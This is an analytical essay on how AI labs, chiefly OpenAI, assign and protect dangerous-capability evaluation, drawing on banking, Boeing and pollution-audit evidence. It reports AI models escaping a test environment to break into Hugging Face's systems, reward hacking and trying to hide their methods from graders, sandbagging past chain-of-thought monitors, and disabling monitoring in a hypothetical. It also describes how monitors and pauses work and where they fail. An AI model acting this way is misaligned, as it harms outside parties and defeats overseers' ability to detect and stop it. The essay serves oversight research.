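OpenAI says in its 2025 framework that a model that could get past sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring, and could also work alone for long periods, could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". The biology lead relies on monitoring to catch people misusing the model, so the cybersecurity lead's findings matter to the biology lead too.

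The rules only partly reflect this. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that cybersecurity is the only category in which a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment. For biology, OpenAI lists a similar requirement only as a possible response to long-range autonomy, so it depends on someone testing for autonomy. OpenAI also lets evaluators argue that a model is safe because it can't act on its own, and that argument relies on the same tests. If nobody keeps the tests up to date, subject leads could keep citing an old result.

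Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, affects every subject because it can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to, seemed able to sandbag while evading monitors designed to catch it. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 51 percent at the maximum. These findings don't show that Astra sandbagged its biology tests, but expertise in biology won't help the biology lead rule that out. Three subject leads working separately would probably tackle the problem in three different ways.

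An imaginary company shows how separate judgements can go wrong. It runs one monitoring service for all its models, whether customers or employees are using them. The biology lead finds that a new model could help a novice make a known pathogen. Refusals stop 99 in 100 determined attempts to get this help, and monitoring stops 99 in 100 of the rest, so about 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds. The lead judges this rate acceptable.

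The cybersecurity lead finds that the model can switch off the monitoring service, but only after about 20 hours of uninterrupted work. Customers' sessions end after one hour, so this lead accepts the risk too. The self-improvement lead approves a plan to let the model run research experiments inside the company for three days at a time. The model speeds up research only slightly, so this risk also looks acceptable.

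The model now has 72 hours, and it needs only 20 to switch off the monitoring. If it does, 1 in 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen will succeed, which is 100 times the rate the biology lead accepted. None of the leads made a mistake within their own subject. The biology lead assumed that monitoring would stay on, the cybersecurity lead assumed that sessions would stay short, and neither knew about the research plan.

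They could have avoided this by writing down the assumptions behind each judgement and who controls them. The cybersecurity lead's entry would read "no session longer than 20 hours", and anyone who wanted a longer one would have to ask the lead first.

### Keeping standards comparable

Even when risks don't interact, a head of safety can't compare results from groups that test differently, so "Below High" should mean the same thing in every report.

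Testing effort is one reason groups' results may differ. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available tools, but lets evaluators adjust these to the case. In some cybersecurity tests, OpenAI let models reason far more than its products allow. If a biology group tested the same model at ordinary settings, a low score might only reflect less testing effort.

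Groups may also leave different safety margins. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* said the company was planning as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This was reasonable because scores on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27 percent to 76 percent between August and November 2025. A group whose scores rise slowly could reasonably leave a smaller margin, as long as its readers know the margin is smaller.

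Evaluators can reach opposite conclusions from the same score if they have different burdens of proof. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and a model scores 52, plus or minus ten points. Evaluators who must show that the model is dangerous will rate it below the threshold, while those who must show that it is safe will treat it as having crossed. OpenAI applied the second, stricter rule to Astra in August, when it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models this way "out of an abundance of caution", but it doesn't promise to do so in every subject.

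OpenAI's documents define severe harm differently, so groups that start from different documents will prepare for different events. The 2025 framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 2026 document, which follows legal definitions, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Each group can state its effort, margin, burden of proof and definition of harm at the top of every report. The Safety Advisory Group, which receives all the reports, could return any that leave these out. Identical tests would not work across subjects. Giving each test the same number of hours would be pointless, because a laboratory study in biology may take months, while an automated hacking test can run overnight.

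### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a well-documented case of a danger that did not fit within one subject. It happened before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team at the end of that month, so it is not evidence of the break-up's effects. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness when staff missed the early warnings.

According to its technical report, OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, to measure how well models could find and exploit software flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale, and a research model that it had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. Both ran without the usual safeguards. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and instead of giving up, the models often looked for ways to obtain the answers.

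The models ran as many separate agents and exchanged messages through a shared internal service. They used flaws in that service to reach the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, where they expected to find solutions. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The break-in took hacking skill, but also persistence, coordination and a readiness to cheat. The models also sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide how they had reached an answer from automated graders. OpenAI found no case where these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. The incident therefore involved at least two of the Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards.

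OpenAI did not monitor all its test runs equally. Security tools covered the research network, but monitoring of the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, was less complete. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had concentrated on models in use internally and on major training runs, which it considered the riskiest. The technical report describes a narrower focus, mainly on internal coding. The ExploitGym runs evidently fell outside that focus, since OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

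The technical report records several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
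| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |

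Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not notice the agents' activity until 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first sighting in May.

OpenAI does not name a team or person responsible for the runs. The dates suggest that information did not reach the people who needed it. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Part of the reason may be that an agent scanning a network looks much like expected behaviour during a hacking test.

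OpenAI explains that agents can behave in ways that "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It now plans to specify which teams must respond to such behaviour and who may pause the activity, which suggests that neither was clear enough before.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore leaves out the decisions of May and June, which matter most for establishing who owned the risk.

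### Choosing a remedy

The simplest remedy is a default owner, one person who is responsible for any unassigned risk or puzzling finding until someone else accepts it. The team that saw the agents' messages in May would then have known whom to tell. But colleagues may overload the default owner by handing over everything awkward, and no one person is an expert on both nuclear weapons and sandbagging. A deadline of perhaps two weeks for the default owner to find a permanent owner or start the work would keep the backlog from growing indefinitely.

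In a joint review, the subject leads also read one another's results and question the assumptions behind them. This would probably have caught the imaginary company's monitoring problem. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already does something similar for each covered release. But OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident, so a review held only before releases might not have covered it. The leads should also meet when the company plans to give a model more time, tools or access internally, and after any alert that nobody can explain.

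Such a review is also a place to compare tests. After the incident, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding systems. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got a different result when it put Astra in a simulated hacking test where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, which fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet. Astra often suspected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real setting. Still, a cybersecurity lead who saw only OpenAI's result would be too confident in the model.

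A cross-risk lead is the most expensive remedy and, with enough authority, the most effective. This person works full time on combinations of risks, sets the common standards and can order a test that no subject lead has proposed. The chief evaluator in the previous section's imaginary company could fill this role. Without the power to order tests, a cross-risk lead can only read other people's reports, and the subject leads will usually know more about any single result. Saachi Jain is the nearest equivalent at OpenAI, but she probably cannot do this full time.

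A company should name the default owner on the day it splits the team, since this takes only a decision, and hold the first joint review before its next release. If its models can already attack well-defended systems and work unaided, as Astra can, it should also have a cross-risk lead. That lead is the natural owner of long-range autonomy and sandbagging, because every subject group relies on the results of those tests. A senior alignment researcher could own autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, with help from the cybersecurity group. The nuclear category needs someone with access to classified information, and the default owner should keep it until the company finds that person.

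## How fast evaluators can intervene from inside and outside development

Once every risk has an owner, a company needs to know how quickly that owner can get something changed. Speed is the best argument for embedding evaluators in development groups.

### What evaluators gain inside development

A company saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. Evaluators who can test each checkpoint can see an ability or a bad habit growing, which they can't do if they receive only the finished model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model responsible and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden evaluation code, had become more common during the run. Someone testing checkpoints for cheating could have noticed this in time to change the training.

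Some fixes are practical only during development because they require more training, and there is rarely time for that a week before launch. In 2026, for example, OpenAI staff found that the company's models were bad at remembering instructions during long tasks. The company trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model stayed within its limits for longer.

Evaluators with access to the tools and transcripts can also learn why a test gave a strange result. In one biology test for Astra, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. According to OpenAI's system card, transcripts showed that some checkpoints had inferred that only one would from a setting in the test environment with "single_true" in its name. A tester who received only the scores could not have found this flaw. OpenAI is retiring the test.

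A standalone team could have all of this if the company gave it automatic access to checkpoints, transcripts and engineers. Without that access, the team has to ask for each one and wait, which an embedded evaluator usually doesn't have to do.

### Where the days go

The time it takes to intervene has four parts: waiting for the next test, testing, reviewing the result and deciding what to do. Suppose a company tests a model in training every 30 days. A dangerous ability could appear on any day between tests, so the average wait for the next test is 15 days. If the test takes 5 days, the review 5 and the decision 2, the company intervenes 27 days after the ability appears, on average.

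The company then embeds its evaluators, who run a smaller, automated test every two days. The average wait falls to 1 day and the test takes 1 day, but the review still takes 5 days and the decision 2, for a total of 9 days. If the ability appears 20 days before launch, the company would reach a decision a week after launch on the old schedule, but would have 11 days left to fix the problem on the new one.

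That is a large gain, but review and decision now take up seven of the nine days. Embedding might shorten the review slightly, because the evaluator can ask a nearby engineer how the model was set up. It won't make an ambiguous result clear or make senior managers available sooner.

Frequent testing can slow the review. A test every two days produces 15 reports a month. If the reviewers take one report at a time and spend five days on each, they finish six a month and the backlog grows by nine. The company therefore has to agree which results need a full review and which the evaluators can simply record.

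The example also assumes that a one-day test finds whatever a five-day test would. If the short test randomly misses the ability half the time, repeating it every two days adds only two days to the average delay. But repetition doesn't help if the test is too short for the ability to show. PostTrainBench Lite, one of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement, gives a model five hours to improve another model by further training, while the full version allows ten. A model that needed seven hours would do badly on the short version no matter how often evaluators ran it.

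### OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026

Monitoring removes most of the waiting and testing because it examines what a model does as it works. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced new monitoring rules for its research, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident.

The system first uses simple detectors to check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). The detectors pass anything suspicious to slower, more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes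 of the page that the alert is a false alarm.

When everyone meets these targets, the pause comes within an hour of the system detecting the activity, compared with about five and a half hours on 19 July. The hour does not include any time before detection, and OpenAI says it aims for or expects both steps but does not guarantee them.

An hour is also a long time for an AI agent. During the July incident, one agent gave another a deadline of six minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe cases to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown. Its monitor on the public version of Astra can already pause or end many conversations without waiting for a person. Under the August rules, stopping a training run still required a person, probably because a mistaken stop there is far more disruptive than interrupting one conversation.

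The rules cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they cover all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference (running a model to produce output) it monitors. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, but if the share were a quarter of all inference, monitoring would add 5 percent to total inference compute.

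Earlier in 2026, OpenAI was already using GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents and flag misbehaviour within 30 minutes, as AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* describes. The August rules extended monitoring to many more runs and set out what staff should do when they were unsure about an alert.

The rules depend on the monitor detecting a problem, and a model's written reasoning can mislead the monitor. Forlini raised this concern at the time, citing research by Anthropic and others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning.

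OpenAI's system card two weeks later reported mixed test results. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of them with GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every successful attack, even when Astra was trying to hide. The new rules should therefore work better against break-ins than against sandbagging.

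Monitoring also can't replace capability tests, because watching a model write code for a week won't show whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

The best feature of OpenAI's rules is that doubt now leads to a pause, whereas in June on-call staff let a suspicious run continue.

A company can treat its capability tests the same way. Before a training run starts, evaluators and developers agree on a score at which the run will pause, and the review takes place during the pause. The table adds such a rule to the earlier example.

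| Arrangement | Wait | Test | Review before acting | Decision before acting | Days until the company acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every 30 days | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Test every 30 days, with a stop rule | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Test every 2 days | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Test every 2 days, with a stop rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Frequent testing saves 18 days and the stop rule saves seven, so on these numbers a company that still tests monthly should first test more often. Frequent testing requires access to checkpoints, which a company can give to a standalone team as easily as to embedded evaluators. With that access, both kinds of team need nine days without a stop rule and two days with one, so the rule may matter more than where the evaluators sit.

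People also set a fairer limit before they know whose product it will delay. After a bad result, developers will look for faults in the test, and they may well find some. A stop rule keeps the model idle while they argue their case.

The rule needs to specify what pauses (training, internal use or both) and what evidence would allow work to restart. OpenAI has such a rule for one stage. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI put Astra through a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. It then restricted access for an initial period before making the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent.

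False alarms are the main drawback of this rule. Suppose evaluators run 50 tests in 100 days, and one test in ten wrongly shows a dangerous ability. If each of the roughly five mistaken pauses lasts the full seven days of review and decision, the company loses about 35 days of training, and researchers will understandably demand a higher limit. Running a second test of a different kind within a day of each pause would protect the rule better than raising the limit, because it would end most of the mistaken pauses quickly, as long as the two tests don't tend to make the same mistakes.

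### When a launch date shortens testing

A launch date can also limit the time for testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its catastrophic-risk tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The company replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds, from the same report, that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week with newer models, and that a current tester called the change "reckless". When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated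 Preparedness Framework.

The comparison with GPT-4 probably makes the cut look worse than it was, since OpenAI had automated more of its tests by 2025 and could do more in a day. The reply was still poor, because a framework describes the tests a company intends to run and doesn't show that testers had time to run them.

Embedded evaluators can do much of their work before the rush before release. But they can test the final model together with its final safeguards only near the end, when both exist. A company that shortens the last stage of testing therefore loses testing that earlier work can't replace.

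### How long testing takes in 2026

Outside assessors still often get only days to test a model. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including only two with high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but it did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing period was short and Astra was often aware of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute also said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It could not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when the model works as an agent.

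The institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5 in April 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final version of the safeguards itself.

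Anthropic has also given outside evaluators short testing periods. They had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The paper contrasts this with the European Union's code of practice, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that independent organisations rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

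OpenAI's own evaluators had longer. They were testing some version of Astra in early August, about four weeks before its release on 3 September. The system card does not give the total length of this testing, but it does for some parts. In one test, Astra worked for 29 hours before it broke into a browser. Experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Those 41 hours are more than half of the three days Apollo had.

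Extra computing power shortens some tests but not others. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip. Spread evenly over 10,000 such chips, that work would take about 20 hours. Adding chips doesn't shorten a single long attack in the same way, because each step depends on the last. Tests that need expert review are also limited by how many transcripts the experts can read in a day.

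Laboratory studies are slower still. OpenAI treated Astra as High for biology based on written tests, but noted that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion. This precaution makes sense when a test is slow, because the company can lower the rating later if the evidence supports it.

### A fixed minimum period or continuous testing

A fixed minimum testing period keeps a launch date from cutting testing short, and a regulator can check whether a company observed it. It also gives testers time to do more than run existing tools. Charnock and colleagues argue that in three weeks or less, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses and usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A longer period also gives testers a chance to catch their own mistakes. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health test because of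 a faulty setup. That error was unrelated to catastrophic risk, but a similar one could occur in a test for such risks.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model may change so much during a 20-business-day test period that evaluators end up testing something different from what the company releases. Twenty business days are also four weeks, so a company that launches a model every six weeks would spend two-thirds of each cycle in the test period.

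Continuous testing keeps up with a changing model and can go on after release, so it can catch behaviour that a short review misses. For example, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview as an agent. According to *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Long tasks on a network were hard to reproduce in a short test. A 20-day review would have been more likely to catch the behaviour, but might also have missed it.

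However, continuous testing is easier to cut without anyone noticing. Testers can point to the missing eight days if a company promises 20 and allows 12, but a company that promises to test continuously can drop the slowest tests one at a time and still claim to be keeping its promise.

The European *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats risk assessment as part of a model's entire lifecycle and calls for both a minimum evaluation period and continuous checks on whether safeguards work. Companies that embed their evaluators should do the same, running automated tests throughout training and reserving a minimum period at the end for slower work and outside assessors.

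That period should start once the company has stopped changing the model and its safeguards. If it has to make a change after that, evaluators can repeat the tests that the change might affect without restarting the whole period. A new filter for biology questions might need three more days of testing. Further training could affect any of the results, so it should restart the full period. Minor updates to a released model could have a shorter minimum, provided the evaluators, not the product's managers, decide which updates are minor.

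## Keeping judgement independent when evaluators work beside developers

An evaluator who rules that an update is minor saves colleagues weeks of testing. Embedded evaluators often make such decisions while working beside people who hope for a particular answer, and even a completely honest evaluator can lean towards it.

### How closeness changes a judgement

A hypothetical evaluator in a cybersecurity group has 12 days until launch. The model has scored 52 percent on a test with a threshold of 60 percent. Better attack tools might push the score over the threshold, but they would take four days to build. The evaluator decides that few real attackers would go to that trouble and reports the 52 percent. That decision is defensible, but with no launch pending, the same evaluator might have built the tools to find out. If so, the deadline shared with the developers affected how hard the company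 tested.

Ambiguous results also leave room for judgement. Suppose the model finds the right flaw in a program but fails the task because it mistypes a command. An evaluator can count this as a failure, because the attack didn't work, or as a near success, because an attacker would try again. A developer at the next desk will usually have an argument for calling it a failure, and may well be right, since developers know their models best. But the evaluator rarely hears an equally good argument for calling it a near success.

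Loyalty makes such arguments more persuasive, because reporting a crossed threshold can mean that friends lose a launch they have worked on for months. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a suggestion by Bazerman and co-authors that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests.

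Pay weakens independence more slowly, and the manager who sets it doesn't need to threaten anyone. An evaluator who held up two launches last year will probably seem less helpful to that manager than one who held up none, and the next performance review will reflect that. After a few rounds of promotion, most senior evaluators will be people who rarely object, even if nobody ever changed an opinion to please the manager.

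### What an all-clear is worth

These habits make an all-clear less reliable. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have crossed a threshold. Evaluators raise false alarms on 5 percent of the other 800 and correctly clear 760. If they miss 10 percent of the crossings, they also wrongly clear 20 models, so 2.6 percent of their 780 all-clears are wrong. If they miss 40 percent, they wrongly clear 80, and 9.5 percent of their 840 all-clears are wrong.

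Let p be the probability, before testing, that a model has crossed the threshold, m the share of crossings that evaluators miss, and f the rate of false alarms. The probability that a model has crossed despite an all-clear is then pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)). This probability rises as models improve and crossings become more likely. If p is 50 percent and f is 5 percent, a cleared model has a 9.5 percent chance of having crossed even when evaluators miss only 10 percent of crossings, and a chance of almost 30 percent when they miss 40 percent.

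A board would struggle to notice the difference from the results alone. In the first example, the share of models that get an all-clear rises only from 78 to 84 percent. A company that tests ten models a year would expect about eight all-clears in either case.

Evaluators can miss many more threshold crossings if they recheck every alarm but never an all-clear, a habit that looks like good science. Suppose they drop an alarm unless a second test agrees. If each test catches 90 percent of crossings and the tests' errors are independent, this raises the share they miss from 10 percent to 19 percent. Requiring five agreeing tests in a row raises it to 41 percent. False alarms almost disappear, so developers will probably think the testing has improved.

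### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Some of the best evidence on these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit yearly audits. Duflo and colleagues studied 473 of these plants, which hired and paid private firms to measure their emissions for the state regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a different system for two years.

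Under the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The fee averaged 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000, which was less than honest measurement usually cost and suggests that some auditors had not taken all the readings they reported.

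The researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limits. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent, and pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen and paid them.

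The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

Only part of this applies to AI evaluation. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented numbers to keep customers, which is much cruder than an honest evaluator favouring a convenient interpretation. An engineer can also remeasure a chimney's emissions within days, but nobody has an equally direct way to check whether a model has crossed a biology threshold. Still, the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so a company shouldn't rely on hiring people of good character. The rules against cheating in Gujarat's old system had plainly failed.

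A study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is closer to an AI company's situation because it compares two teams inside one credit-rating agency. The surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was more concerned with winning business. The size of the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

### The standing of a risk officer

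A bank's chief risk officer, like a head of safety, is a senior employee who tries to restrain colleagues' risk-taking. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored each bank on whether it had a risk officer, whether that officer was an executive and among the five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The score also covered how often the board's risk committee met and its members' financial experience.

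They compared this score with the bank's tail risk (the average loss on its shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days) in the following year. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower tail risk, depending on the statistical model. In the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, the figure was 10.6 percent.

Ellul and Yerramilli caution that a bank's attitude to risk may determine both how much risk it takes and how much power it gives its risk officer. They tried to rule out that this attitude fully explains their results, but acknowledge that its effect is very difficult to separate from that of the officer's power. The banks hit hardest by the Russian crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk controls more than other banks afterwards, so a bad experience doesn't necessarily change a company's habits.

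The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provided a tougher test, because it forced banks above certain sizes to set up a board risk committee, appoint a chief risk officer, or both. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them. They summarised a later version in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Of 120 statistical tests, 3 percent showed significantly lower risk, 14 percent significantly higher risk and 83 percent no significant effect.

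These findings are compatible. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having the post or the committee makes a difference, while Ellul and Yerramilli largely measured how much standing the post or committee had. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* supports this reading. It found lower risk at banks that set up committees voluntarily, especially expert ones, but no reduction at banks that were legally required to set them up.

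Balasubramanyan and colleagues describe research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin in which banks took on more risk after hiring a risk officer, perhaps because the appointment made them feel entitled to do so. An AI company could similarly treat having a head of safety as a reason to launch sooner.

Embedding a risk officer in the business offers no guarantee either. The London unit behind JPMorgan Chase's $6 billion trading loss in 2012 had its own risk officer, according to Bank Director's *Do risk committees and chief risk officers make banks safer*. The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, testified that the unit had misinformed senior management. But JPMorgan's bank-wide chief risk officer and board risk committee also failed to prevent the loss.

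The percentages from banking don't apply to AI. A bank's losses show up in its share price every day, whereas an AI company could misjudge its models for years without visible harm. The method is still useful, because a board could compare the head of safety's rank and pay with the chief research officer's. A large gap would show how much weight the company gives the job, though it would not prove that anyone had ignored a warning.

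### Employees who judge their own company's aircraft

Boeing's certifying employees are the nearest equivalent to embedded evaluators. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets more than 1,000 of them approve designs, witness tests and inspect work on its behalf. After two crashes of the 737 MAX, Congress ordered an expert panel review of how well such arrangements worked. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published in February 2024, draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

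Boeing had by then reorganised the management of these employees to protect them from pressure. The panel concluded that this had reduced but not removed the opportunities for interference and retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings Boeing used for temporary layoffs. Supervisors who controlled engineers' pay and careers also helped assess their certification work each year. Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The procedures the panel read still described the old structure.

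Some Boeing employees told an FAA-appointed panel that they missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing responded that it strictly prohibits retaliation. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

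Interviews can show that employees fear for their pay, but not how many approvals were wrong as a result. Boeing gave the panel no figures on whether its reforms had worked, so the effect of the reforms is also unknown. Still, these employees act for a regulator, under formal rules against interference. Most AI evaluators have no such backing, so they have more reason to worry about a manager's opinion.

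### Safety and ethics staff in technology companies

Evidence from technology companies is thinner. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into AI products. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches and to express their concerns in the metrics those companies rewarded. Frequent reorganisations cut them off from knowledge and relationships they needed, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

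Evaluators are in a somewhat stronger position because they can point to scores and thresholds. The finding about reorganisations applies to them more directly. The Next Web's account of the Financial Times report says OpenAI's repeated reshuffles have frustrated its staff.

The recent accounts from inside OpenAI, such as that of the tester who called shortened testing "reckless" in 2025, come from a few people, some of them anonymous. They justify asking questions, but they don't show how often working beside developers has changed an evaluation's result.

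### When separation makes testing worse

A separate team's finding that a model is safe can also be unreliable. Without good access to the model, even an impartial team will sometimes fail to notice that it has crossed a risk threshold. The team may spend months testing for an attack that specialists no longer consider important, because nobody told it about a newer one. Developers may also ignore its warnings.

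The Boeing panel found that separation caused problems at the company too. Some employees hesitated to talk to certifying colleagues about compliance because a heated conversation could look like interference. In some parts of the company, staff could not share information openly with certifying engineers during design, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering. Certifying engineers outside Washington State, away from Boeing's main sites, felt isolated.

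A fair comparison has to count both the crossings evaluators miss and those they detect but explain away. The table uses invented figures for both, with the same 20 percent starting chance and 5 percent false alarm rate as before.

| Arrangement | Crossings detected | Share of those reported | Crossings missed overall | Chance of a crossing after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate team with poor access | 65% | 100% | 35% | 8.4% |
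| Embedded evaluators without protections | 90% | 80% | 28% | 6.9% |
| Embedded evaluators with protections | 90% | 95% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Separate team with full access | 90% | 100% | 10% | 2.6% |

On these numbers, a company that moves an isolated evaluation team in with the developers makes its all-clears more reliable, even if it does nothing to protect the evaluators' judgement. Protecting their judgement roughly halves the remaining risk. A separate team with full access does best, but the assumption that it reports every crossing it detects is generous, because its members may own shares in the company and so gain from a successful launch even if they work apart from the developers.

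### Choosing protections

Moving decisions about pay and promotion outside the assessed group is probably the most valuable protection, judging by Gujarat and Boeing. The head of safety or a senior evaluator should write each evaluator's review and decide salary, bonus, promotion and any layoff ranking. Developers can still comment in writing on whether the evaluator is competent and punctual, as long as the evaluator can read and answer the comments. No part of the bonus should depend on a launch date.

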